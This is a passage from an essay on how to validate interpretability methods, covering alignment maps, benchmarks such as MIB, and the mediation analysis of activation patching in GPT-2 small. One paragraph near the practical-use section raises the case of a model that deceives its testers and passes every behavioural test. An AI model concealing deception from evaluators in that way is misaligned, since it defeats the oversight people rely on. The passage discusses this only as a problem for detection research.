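- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and his co-authors prove that the assumption about distinct activations almost surely holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

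Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations still determine which input the network received. A complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables, and use those values as its new coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can send the result to some activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Every prediction comes true, but the map, rather than the network, has computed the algorithm's variables.

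The experiments suggest that this can happen with maps that researchers train in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to over 99% accuracy on a version of the matching task that used vectors in place of shapes, then compared linear maps with flexible non-linear ones. With linear maps, the fit to the algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which seems to show where the network represents the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, every layer fitted almost perfectly. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

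They repeated this for IOI with Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm's single variable records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest models after full training, although neither ever learns the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, and the problem is in this respect worse in practice than in theory.

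The result is milder in other respects. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. On the matching task, accuracy for one of the three algorithms, which first copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small. When Sutter and his co-authors trained the IOI map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They suggest that a map should count as evidence only if it also works on new cases.

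I think this is the most promising solution, but it still makes assumptions about encoding. Requiring a map to work for new names assumes that the network encodes word order in the same way whichever names occur. A network that handled each pair of names separately would fail the test even if it tracked the order correctly.

The usual solution is to restrict the maps to linear ones, and some evidence supports it. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, while an eight-layer non-linear map was near-perfect from the start. Sutter and his co-authors find this suggestive but say that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task. Using linear maps to show that the encoding is linear is also circular.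 Researchers had earlier debated how powerful a probe could be before it learned the task by itself, without settling the question.

The theorem therefore shows that causal abstraction needs some restriction on the maps, though not that the restriction has to come from a finished theory of the network. Still, a researcher who claims that the network itself computes Y₁ and Y₂ needs some reason to think that the permitted maps match how the network encodes information.

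### Revising the hypothesis

If no such theory exists yet, researchers might start from a guess and improve it. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' principles for inferring mechanisms include treating the unit of explanation (a neuron, feature, head or circuit) as a hypothesis and revisiting it once the results are in. They say the usual mistake is to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level the method happened to give good results.

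Hu and his co-authors take their evidence from both brains and artificial networks. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after they excluded every neuron that responded selectively to it, so a study of single neurons could have missed how the information is organised. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance for the task. But other studies have found single units that respond to a recognisable concept and change behaviour when manipulated. Neither single units nor populations are the right level in general, so Hu and his co-authors suggest checking a neighbouring level. For example, a researcher who finds a selective unit could test whether the computation survives in the wider population.

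Their zebra finch example shows that causal relevance isn't the same as causal role, but an example from mice better shows how interventions can test a hypothesis about organisation. Before a delayed movement, matching areas in the two halves of the mouse brain both show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side and looked only at the final movement might have concluded that the area hardly mattered. Backup heads in GPT-2 small can mislead experimenters in the same way.

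The result can also lead researchers to reconsider their choice of unit. Features from separately trained sparse autoencoders can differ even when they span much the same subspaces. The subspace is then probably a better unit than the single feature.

Other researchers hope to derive assumptions about units from an account of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call *learning mechanics*. They compare its relation to interpretability with that of physics to biology. They name four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave implicit: features are directions in activation space, features and circuits are located in particular components, only a few of them matter on any one input, and complex computations consist of simpler modules. A theory of learning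 could make these assumptions precise, establish when they hold, and perhaps derive them from the training process and the statistics of the data. It could also explain how particular mechanisms form.

Interpretability would in turn supply phenomena for the theory to explain. It has already done so with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, and with the wave-like features that networks learn for some algebraic tasks.

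The four assumptions overlap heavily with the conditions the methods need. Anyone who derived them from facts about training would have grounds for trusting a linear map or a search over heads that didn't depend on those methods' own results. But Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among their open problems, and they expect that working up to a theory of large language models will take considerable time. Waiting for the theory before using the methods would also deprive theorists of much of what they want to explain.

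### How thermometry got out of the same circle

Researchers need interpretability methods to learn about a network, but they can't trust those methods without already knowing something about the network. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, as the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer relies on a rule linking the mercury's volume to its temperature, for instance that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing the rule requires comparing volume with temperature at many points, which takes a thermometer that already works.

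Thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. The makers had no independent way to measure the true temperature and check which liquid was right.

Chang answers that physicists never found a secure starting point and didn't need one. People began with their sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that the liquid in a simple tube rises when things get warmer. They could then use the tube to correct that sense. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that comes out of hot water and warm to a hand that comes out of cold, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same height both times.

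In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He could therefore prefer air thermometers while assuming hardly any theory of heat. Their agreement didn't prove that air expands evenly, because instruments can agree and all be wrong. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular substance, and physicists used it to correct the gas thermometers their experiments had relied on. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage starts from an imperfect standard and improves it.

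Something similar has happened on a small scale in interpretability. Wang and colleagues used ablation to find the backup heads, and now that researchers know about backup heads, they read ablation results more cautiously. Interpretability researchers even have an advantage over Regnault, since they can build a network by hand and know which algorithm it follows, whereas he couldn't make an object whose temperature he knew beforehand. (A trained network may of course be organised quite differently from a hand-built one.)

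But iteration works only if a result can contradict the assumption behind it, as when Regnault's mercury thermometers gave readings that disagreed. A sufficiently flexible alignment map fits whatever algorithm the researcher started with, so the fit can never be evidence against that algorithm. Linear maps can fail to fit, which is a good reason to begin with them even for someone who has no opinion about how networks encode concepts.

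### Conditional theories

Defenders of a separate theory of methods have a good answer to this, which is that their theory can be conditional. It can take the form "if the network encodes a variable linearly, then this procedure will find it." Someone can prove such a statement before anyone knows which networks meet the condition. Econometricians do this when they prove what follows from unconfoundedness without claiming that it holds in any particular labour market. Sutter and colleagues also end with conditional advice, which is that linear maps may be the right choice for those who have reason to believe the features they are looking for are linear.

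Even the theory of the kitchen scale requires the load to be much denser than air. A helium balloon would pull upwards on the scale and give a nonsensical mass. Cooks can ignore this condition because they know that flour is denser than air. Patching also places conditions on the network, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a network meets them.

A distinction from psychology helps separate the two questions. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measurement is valid if and only if the attribute being measured has a strong enough causal influence on the outcome. It distinguishes the *validity potential* of a procedure, considered in the abstract, from the *realised validity* of particular outcomes. A vocabulary test may be excellent, but the score of someone who took it without their reading glasses is weak evidence of their vocabulary.

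In these terms, a conditional theory can establish that distributed alignment search has validity potential for networks with linear encoding. To establish that a score of 95% in one layer of one Pythia model has realised validity, the researcher also needs evidence about that layer.

Such evidence requires more theory for some conditions than for others. To test whether one particular head compensates for another, it may be enough to ablate both and compare the result with ablating each separately, which requires very little theory. Linear encoding is harder to test because the available tests compare maps whose relevance itself depends on how the network encodes things.

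## The case for judging methods by tests and results

A researcher who doesn't know how a network encodes information can still test a method on cases with known answers and check whether decisions based on its results work out. Some researchers think these checks are all the validation a method needs. Engineering has precedents for working without a theory. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that inventors developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error before there was a good theory of flight.

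The telescope is a closer precedent than the engine, because a bad instrument goes on giving readings while a bad engine stops. In 1609 Galileo used a telescope to show Venetian senators ships too far away to see with the naked eye. The ships later sailed into view, which confirmed what the telescope had shown. Kepler did not publish his explanation of how its lenses form an image until 1611.

In interpretability, this approach consists of rules of good practice, benchmarks for comparing methods, and a demand that findings be useful in practice.

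### Rules of good practice

Heimersheim and Nanda base their advice on their own experience with activation patching, and they separate exploring from confirming. To explore, a researcher patches one component at a time, using prompt pairs that differ in a single respect, so each result shows what a component responds to. It helps to start with coarse units, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then move to heads and then to the paths between them. To confirm a circuit, the researcher tests its faithfulness on prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

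Some rules come directly from experiments. Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting a prompt with random noise works only if there is enough noise. With slightly less than an influential earlier study had used, the model could recover the right answer. Anyone can act on this finding without knowing how the model recovers, for instance by using a second prompt instead of noise.

Other rules come with a reason. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that both the head and the neuron matter. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its stored value from the clean run already includes the head's contribution. So when restoring one component restores the behaviour, earlier components may still have contributed much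 of the computation. This follows from the order in which a network computes and can be worked out without experience, so it is a small piece of a theory of the method.

Rules are harder to rely on in new cases when we don't know why they work. Heimersheim and Nanda say that backup components usually make up for only part of what a researcher removes. In one study they made up for about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible. Head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2 small, doesn't fit this pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising it raises the logit difference by 1.085, the second-largest effect of any head. If backup were only partial, noising the head should lower the logit difference at least a little, but noising raised it by 0.473. Someone who saw only the noising result would think that the head works against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote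 "usually", so one exception doesn't refute them, but researchers can't use a rule of thumb to predict where the exceptions will be.

### Networks with a known circuit

The most direct benchmark is a network whose circuit researchers know because they built it. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program, such as one that counts how often each token occurs in a text, into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of the other variables, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The network is not trained, and the programmer knows exactly which components carry out each step.

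Compiled networks look very different internally from trained ones. As a compromise, *InterpBench*, a collection of test networks from Gupta and colleagues (2024), uses ordinary transformers trained to implement a chosen circuit. During training, the researchers swap activations between runs and penalise the network when its output differs from what the circuit would produce, or when a component outside the circuit affects the output.

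Researchers score a method on such a network by having it rate the importance of every *edge*, a connection that carries one component's output to another. They then compare the ratings with the true circuit. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit has a higher rating than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

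Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network of this kind to do IOI with a known circuit. They compared, among others, these methods:

| Method | How it rates an edge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Patches each edge separately and measures the change in output | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates that change from the network's gradients, without running the patch | 0.73 |
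| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (activations version) | Improves the estimate by taking gradients at several steps between the two activations | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | Checks how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, with no intervention | 0.71 |
| Random ratings | | 0.44 |

Exact patching did worse than the approximations to it, and worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of ablating one edge may poorly predict the effect of ablating several together. The first reason doesn't seem sufficient, since fewer examples would add noise, and noise should pull a score towards 0.5. But the random ratings also scored well away from 0.5, so the test may not be very precise. Because the right answer is known, we can tell that something went wrong, but not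 what caused it.

### Comparing methods on ordinary models

Most of *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Nobody has a complete list of the right components for any of them. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the altered prompts in advance so that every method is tested on the same comparison. They also keep some test data private, with names that don't appear in the public IOI data.

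In one half of the benchmark, methods compete to find circuits. With LD for logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = [LD(circuit) − LD(empty)] / [LD(model) − LD(empty)]

where "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If the full model gives 3.5, the empty one −0.5 and the circuit 2.7, then f is 0.8. A method could improve its score by including more components, so Mueller and colleagues calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. They summarise the curve in two ways:

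- The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

CPR and CMD disagree when a circuit outperforms the model. For example, a circuit that leaves out GPT-2 small's negative name movers can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. This raises the circuit's CPR, but CMD counts it as an error because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

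Attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best overall, with a CMD of 0.00 to 0.22 across models and tasks, against roughly 0.7 for random circuits. Circuits found by swapping in values from another prompt scored better than those found by mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation uses the same kind of swap. Their ranking therefore shows which methods best predict the results of patching. This is useful to anyone who needs a substitute that takes less compute than exact patching, but it can't show that patching itself picks out what the model normally uses.

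The other half tests how well methods find where a model stores a given variable, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best in most cases. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons. For the position of the right answer in Llama's multiple-choice task, for example, accuracy averaged across layers was 77% for distributed alignment search, 66% for neurons and 58% for sparse autoencoders.

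Every method did poorly at finding the variable that records whether to carry a one when adding. Results for Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model, were at chance level. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly. Without a known answer to compare against, a low score could result from either a bad method or a wrong hypothesis.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from a competition based on the same benchmark. One team averaged the ratings of several methods and achieved a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD for IOI was 0.04 or less in all four models, but its CMD for multiple choice in Llama was 0.45, compared with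 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner. They report no scores for the new methods on the network with a known circuit, so all the progress is on models where the right answer is unknown.

A high CPR can also be difficult to interpret. On IOI in Gemma-2, one of the original methods has a CPR of 3.20, which means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, recover more than three times the full model's preference for the right name. Circuits that exaggerate the preference this much are a poor description of how the full model works.

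To find variables, one team added non-linear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. Average accuracy in Llama rose from 58% to 70% for the variable that records which country a city is in. Arad and colleagues warn that the trained map may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the problem that Sutter and colleagues described. They want further checks that the model uses what these methods find. A simpler version with less freedom did about equally well, which is mildly reassuring, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model uses the variable.

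### Practical use

Researchers could also judge a finding by whether it helps someone achieve a goal outside interpretability. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call research *actionable* if its insights lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, such as changing how they train a model or whether they trust its output. They assess such research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action's usefulness.

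The IOI study scores low on both counts because it recommends no action, though Orgad and colleagues still consider such groundwork essential. Model editing scores high on both. Earlier research had suggested that MLP layers work like a key-value store, and other researchers used this idea to change individual facts in a model by editing its weights. In another example, researchers extracted new concepts from a chess-playing network and taught them to human players.

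Orgad and colleagues set a demanding standard. They want an interpretability method to beat simpler alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), without damaging the model's other abilities. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

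They ask for demonstrable results and cite earlier calls for them, including one from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who announced a pragmatic programme for interpretability in late 2025.

Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence of understanding, not a replacement for it, because a finding that supports a working application is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the alternatives work. For example, if a researcher edits the layer that patching picked out and the model's answer changes as intended, this supports the patching result only if editing other layers works less well.

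### Whether success on known circuits carries over

Martin Horky, who attended one of Galileo's demonstrations in Bologna in 1610, complained to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but gave false images of the heavens. He was wrong, but his objection was reasonable, because a telescope that showed distant ships accurately might still distort the stars, and nobody could travel to the stars to check.

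Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a specific reason for the same doubt about compiled networks, which is that many of these networks have almost no interaction effects. An interaction effect is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository, interaction effects were below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the effects were still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

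This follows from Tracr's design. Each variable has its own directions, so patching a component affects only the operations that read its output. Effects can interact, rather than simply add up, only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two prompts, as when it compares two counts.

Components in trained networks often interact. Noising and denoising give nearly the same result for a component without interactions, but for head 9.9 in GPT-2 small the results differ almost ninefold. In GPT-2 medium, the two procedures produced almost unrelated rankings of the heads for indirect object identification (IOI), with a correlation of 0.15. A method that ignores interactions could therefore be badly wrong about these models, even though it loses almost nothing on most compiled programs.

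Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that compiled networks lack interactions that matter in trained ones. They don't show that a method's score on compiled networks is a poor predictor of its performance on other networks. They also give no figures for InterpBench's trained networks, which may well contain such interactions.

The results in *MIB* give some reason for concern about those too. Information flow routes and the method that did best overall both had an AUROC of 0.71 on the network with a known circuit. On IOI in Gemma-2, however, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.75, slightly worse than random circuits, while the best overall method had 0.04. Exact edge patching failed on the known circuit but had the lowest CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two metrics measure different things, and only one network with a known circuit was tested, so the comparison is suggestive at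 best.

Supporters of benchmarks can respond by building harder ones. For instance, they could train networks with backup components and see which methods still find the circuit. This would be a real improvement, but they first have to know which properties of trained networks mislead the methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could explain why most Tracr programs are easy because they had worked out the conditions under which interactions vanish. A theory of patching would supply this kind of result about the method.

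### When an intervention works for another reason

Practical success has a different weakness, since an intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form and concludes that the model infers gender from profession. But the neuron might instead respond to any mention of a man. Switching it off would remove the masculine form in either case, though only the first explanation implies that the model is biased.

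Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments showed that the problem illustrated by the imaginary neuron is real. Lee and colleagues also describe a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. Lee and colleagues complain more generally that interventions on features often affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and leave several possible causes.

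The natural reply is that an intervention can be useful without the right explanation. Lee and colleagues themselves count *Sieve* as a success. It used sparse autoencoder features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) to change the code a language model writes. A programmer can run the code and see whether it is better. If it is, it matters little whether the features represent regular expressions or something that usually accompanies them.

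This reply is good enough for claims about what a particular intervention does on inputs like those in the test, when people can observe the result themselves. One example is the claim that suppressing a certain feature halves the number of refusals in chats without making the model's other answers worse. A developer who wants fewer refusals in chats can act on that claim without any theory.

Finding that a feature affects refusal isn't enough to show that the feature is how the model decides to refuse. It also doesn't justify using the feature on a new kind of text, because whether the effect carries over may depend on why it occurred.

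Judging methods by tests and results helps least with claims that something is absent. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly say a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions, and they see this as one of the areas where interpretability has most to offer. But a model that successfully deceived its testers would pass every behavioural test, so its behaviour would not reveal that an interpretability method had missed the deception. A researcher who finds no sign of deception needs a reason to believe that the method would have detected it. Researchers could test the method on networks trained to deceive, but they would then need grounds for thinking that unplanned deception looks the same inside a network.

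## What activation patching measures, and when that equals a component's effect

Denoising and noising head 9.9 of GPT-2 small give effects that differ almost ninefold because the two procedures estimate different quantities. Sampling noise and approximation don't explain the gap, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs and ran every patch exactly. Researchers can derive both quantities with very little knowledge of GPT-2, so this is a good case for testing how far they can state and check a method's conditions before they know the mechanism.

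### Four runs and two effects

The derivation comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which statisticians use to find out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*. For example, if a drug prevents strokes, they may ask how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure. In a patching experiment, the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the mediator is the patched component, and the outcome is the logit difference.

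At the point where a component writes to the residual stream, later layers receive the component's output plus everything else in the stream, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the *bypass*. Each of the two can have its clean or its corrupted value, so there are four possible runs:

| Run | Component | Bypass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) |
| Denoising | clean | corrupted | Y(a′, M(a)) |
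| Noising | corrupted | clean | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) |

The denoising effect, called the *pure indirect effect* (PIE), is the outcome of the denoising run minus that of the corrupted run, so the bypass stays corrupted throughout. The noising effect, or *natural indirect effect* (NIE), is the outcome of the clean run minus that of the noising run, with the bypass clean in both. Subtracting the PIE from the NIE leaves the *interaction*:

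INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. For head 9.9, NIE = 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. The interaction (INT) is the change in the component's effect when the rest of the network switches from corrupted to clean values.

Interactions are familiar in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol seemed to make infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. We can't give alcohol's effect on infection as one number without specifying the drinkers' age, just as we can't give a component's effect as one number without specifying the state of the rest of the network.

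The names of these effects can mislead because papers use them differently. Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001 and defined it with everything else at its baseline value, which corresponds to denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in epidemiology, which calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural" for the other one. Interpretability papers add further names. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which looks for the heads behind tasks such as naming antonyms, inserts a head's average activation from clean prompts into a corrupted prompt and calls the rise in the right answer's probability the "causal indirect effect". Readers need the formula to tell that this is a denoising score.

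"Pure" in "pure indirect effect" means only that the bypass keeps its baseline value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the effect as flowing exclusively through the component, but the same definition gives the noising effect, with its sign reversed, if the clean prompt is the baseline and the corrupted one is the treatment. A researcher who wants to know what a head adds during normal operation has good reason to prefer noising, because it leaves the rest of the network in its normal state. When the interaction is zero, the choice between noising and denoising doesn't matter.

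### The route around every component

A drug that prevented strokes only by lowering blood pressure would have no effect that bypassed the mediator. Components of a transformer are never in this position. After the attention heads of a layer have run, the stream is

stream before the layer + output of the patched head + outputs of the layer's other heads

Patching a head replaces only the middle term, the head's output. Information about the prompt still gets past the head through the stream from before the layer and through the other heads. Information can also bypass an MLP layer, because the layer adds its output to a stream that continues without it. A patch blocks every bypass only if it replaces the whole stream at every position, and this turns one run into the other.

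In the denoising run, later layers receive a clean value from one head, added to a residual stream otherwise computed from the corrupted prompt. Because these layers are nonlinear, they may respond to that value differently than they would in the clean run.

Statisticians call a variable that affects both the mediator and a path that bypasses it a *recanting witness*. In studies of people, it can make the effect along one path impossible to recover, because nobody can take a drug and also have the blood pressure they would have had without it. Interpretability researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with any mixture of values, so they can observe all four outcomes and measure the interaction, which an epidemiologist might have to assume is zero.

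### AND, OR and addition

Three toy networks illustrate the interaction. In each, *m* is the component's value and *b* is the bypass, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Output | Clean run | Denoising run | Noising run | Corrupted run | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: mb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR: m + b − mb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
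| Sum: m + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AND and OR networks are Heimersheim and Nanda's gates, with the bypass as the second input. Denoising misses the component in the AND network, and noising misses it in the OR network. In the sum, the component adds 1 regardless of the bypass's value, so denoising and noising both detect its effect.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same three cases to sort the edges of a circuit. They prove that noising finds every edge that feeds an AND gate or a sum, but not every edge that feeds an OR gate. With denoising, AND and OR are swapped. They therefore label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER (their word for a sum) if both do.

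On IOI in GPT-2 small, the gate labels predicted what happened when Chen and colleagues removed edges. Removing one edge of an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect. For an ADDER gate, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. Circuits found with both noising and denoising were also more complete than circuits of the same size found with noising alone, in that removing them hurt the model's performance more. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, as expected if the heads are backups for each other, while AND gates joined heads with different roles.

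The sorting depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting an edge as found. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving both circuits the same number of edges, which worked acceptably in their tests. But trained heads rarely match one gate type exactly. Head 9.9 behaves mostly like an OR gate but still has a small effect under noising. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the logit difference under both procedures, by 1.614 and 1.249, and fits none of the three types well. Reporting the size of the interaction preserves information that is lost when heads are only labelled by type.

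### How large the interaction can be

Moving a component from its corrupted to its clean value changes the output by the integral of the output's slope with respect to that component. This change is the noising effect if the bypass is held clean and the denoising effect if it is held corrupted. The two effects can differ only if the slope depends on the bypass. In the AND network, the slope with respect to *m* is *b*, which rises from 0 to 1 as the bypass goes from corrupted to clean. In the OR network, it is 1 − *b*, which falls from 1 to 0. In the sum, it is always 1.

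The rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature)

H̄ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The maximum curvature is the largest size the unaveraged matrix reaches on that parallelogram. In the AND network, both changes have length 1 and the curvature is 1, so the interaction is as large as the bound allows.

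The interaction vanishes under either of two conditions:

- The component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts.
- The effects of changing the component and changing the bypass simply add up over that parallelogram. An affine network, whose output changes in proportion to its input, meets this condition however far apart the prompts are.

The second condition explains why most compiled Tracr networks have almost no interactions. The formula with H̄ also requires the network to be smooth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check this by going through the operations that transformers such as GPT-2 use, which doesn't require knowing what any of the weights do.

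The bound implies that denoising and noising will agree when the two prompts are very similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. When they moved a head's patched value gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

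Heimersheim and Nanda advise using similar prompts for exploration, partly because this makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. The bound explains part of this rule of thumb, since it implies that the results of denoising and noising must converge as the prompts become more similar.

Similarity between prompts isn't enough to predict the interaction. When the corrupted prompt had three different names, the correlation for IOI dropped from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The task was the same, so the difference must come from how the two networks respond to it. A small interaction also doesn't always mean the experiment is good. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, but one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three different names.

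The maximum curvature would be difficult to compute in a large model, so the bound is more useful for explaining interactions than for ruling them out. But a researcher can measure the interaction directly by patching in both directions. In GPT-2 small, this takes two ordinary runs and 288 patched runs per prompt pair, twice as many patched runs as patching in only one direction.

### What each ranking misses

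Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings with the IOI circuit, using corrupted prompts with three different names. These are some of their results, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets:

| Head | Class | Denoising effect (PIE) | Noising effect (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
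| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising underrates heads that write the correct name, because when one of them loses its clean value, others still write "Mary". The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Keeping only the top 26 heads under noising would also discard head 9.6, one of the three main name movers.

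Denoising underrates the heads that detect the repeated name and pass its position on. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for these heads to detect. Another reason is probably that the corrupted prompt uses newly drawn names, so the name movers would find no "Mary" to copy even if the restored signal redirected their attention. Restoring a name mover's own clean output helps immediately because that output already contains "Mary".

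The denoising effects behind these averages also vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation across prompts is larger than the effect's average size.

### Patching several heads at once

Researchers usually score heads one at a time and then make claims about a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect of a group is the sum of its members' noising effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more members. For two heads this is

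joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + interaction of A and B

For the circuit's 26 heads, there are about 67 million interaction terms, and none of them shows up in the scores of single heads.

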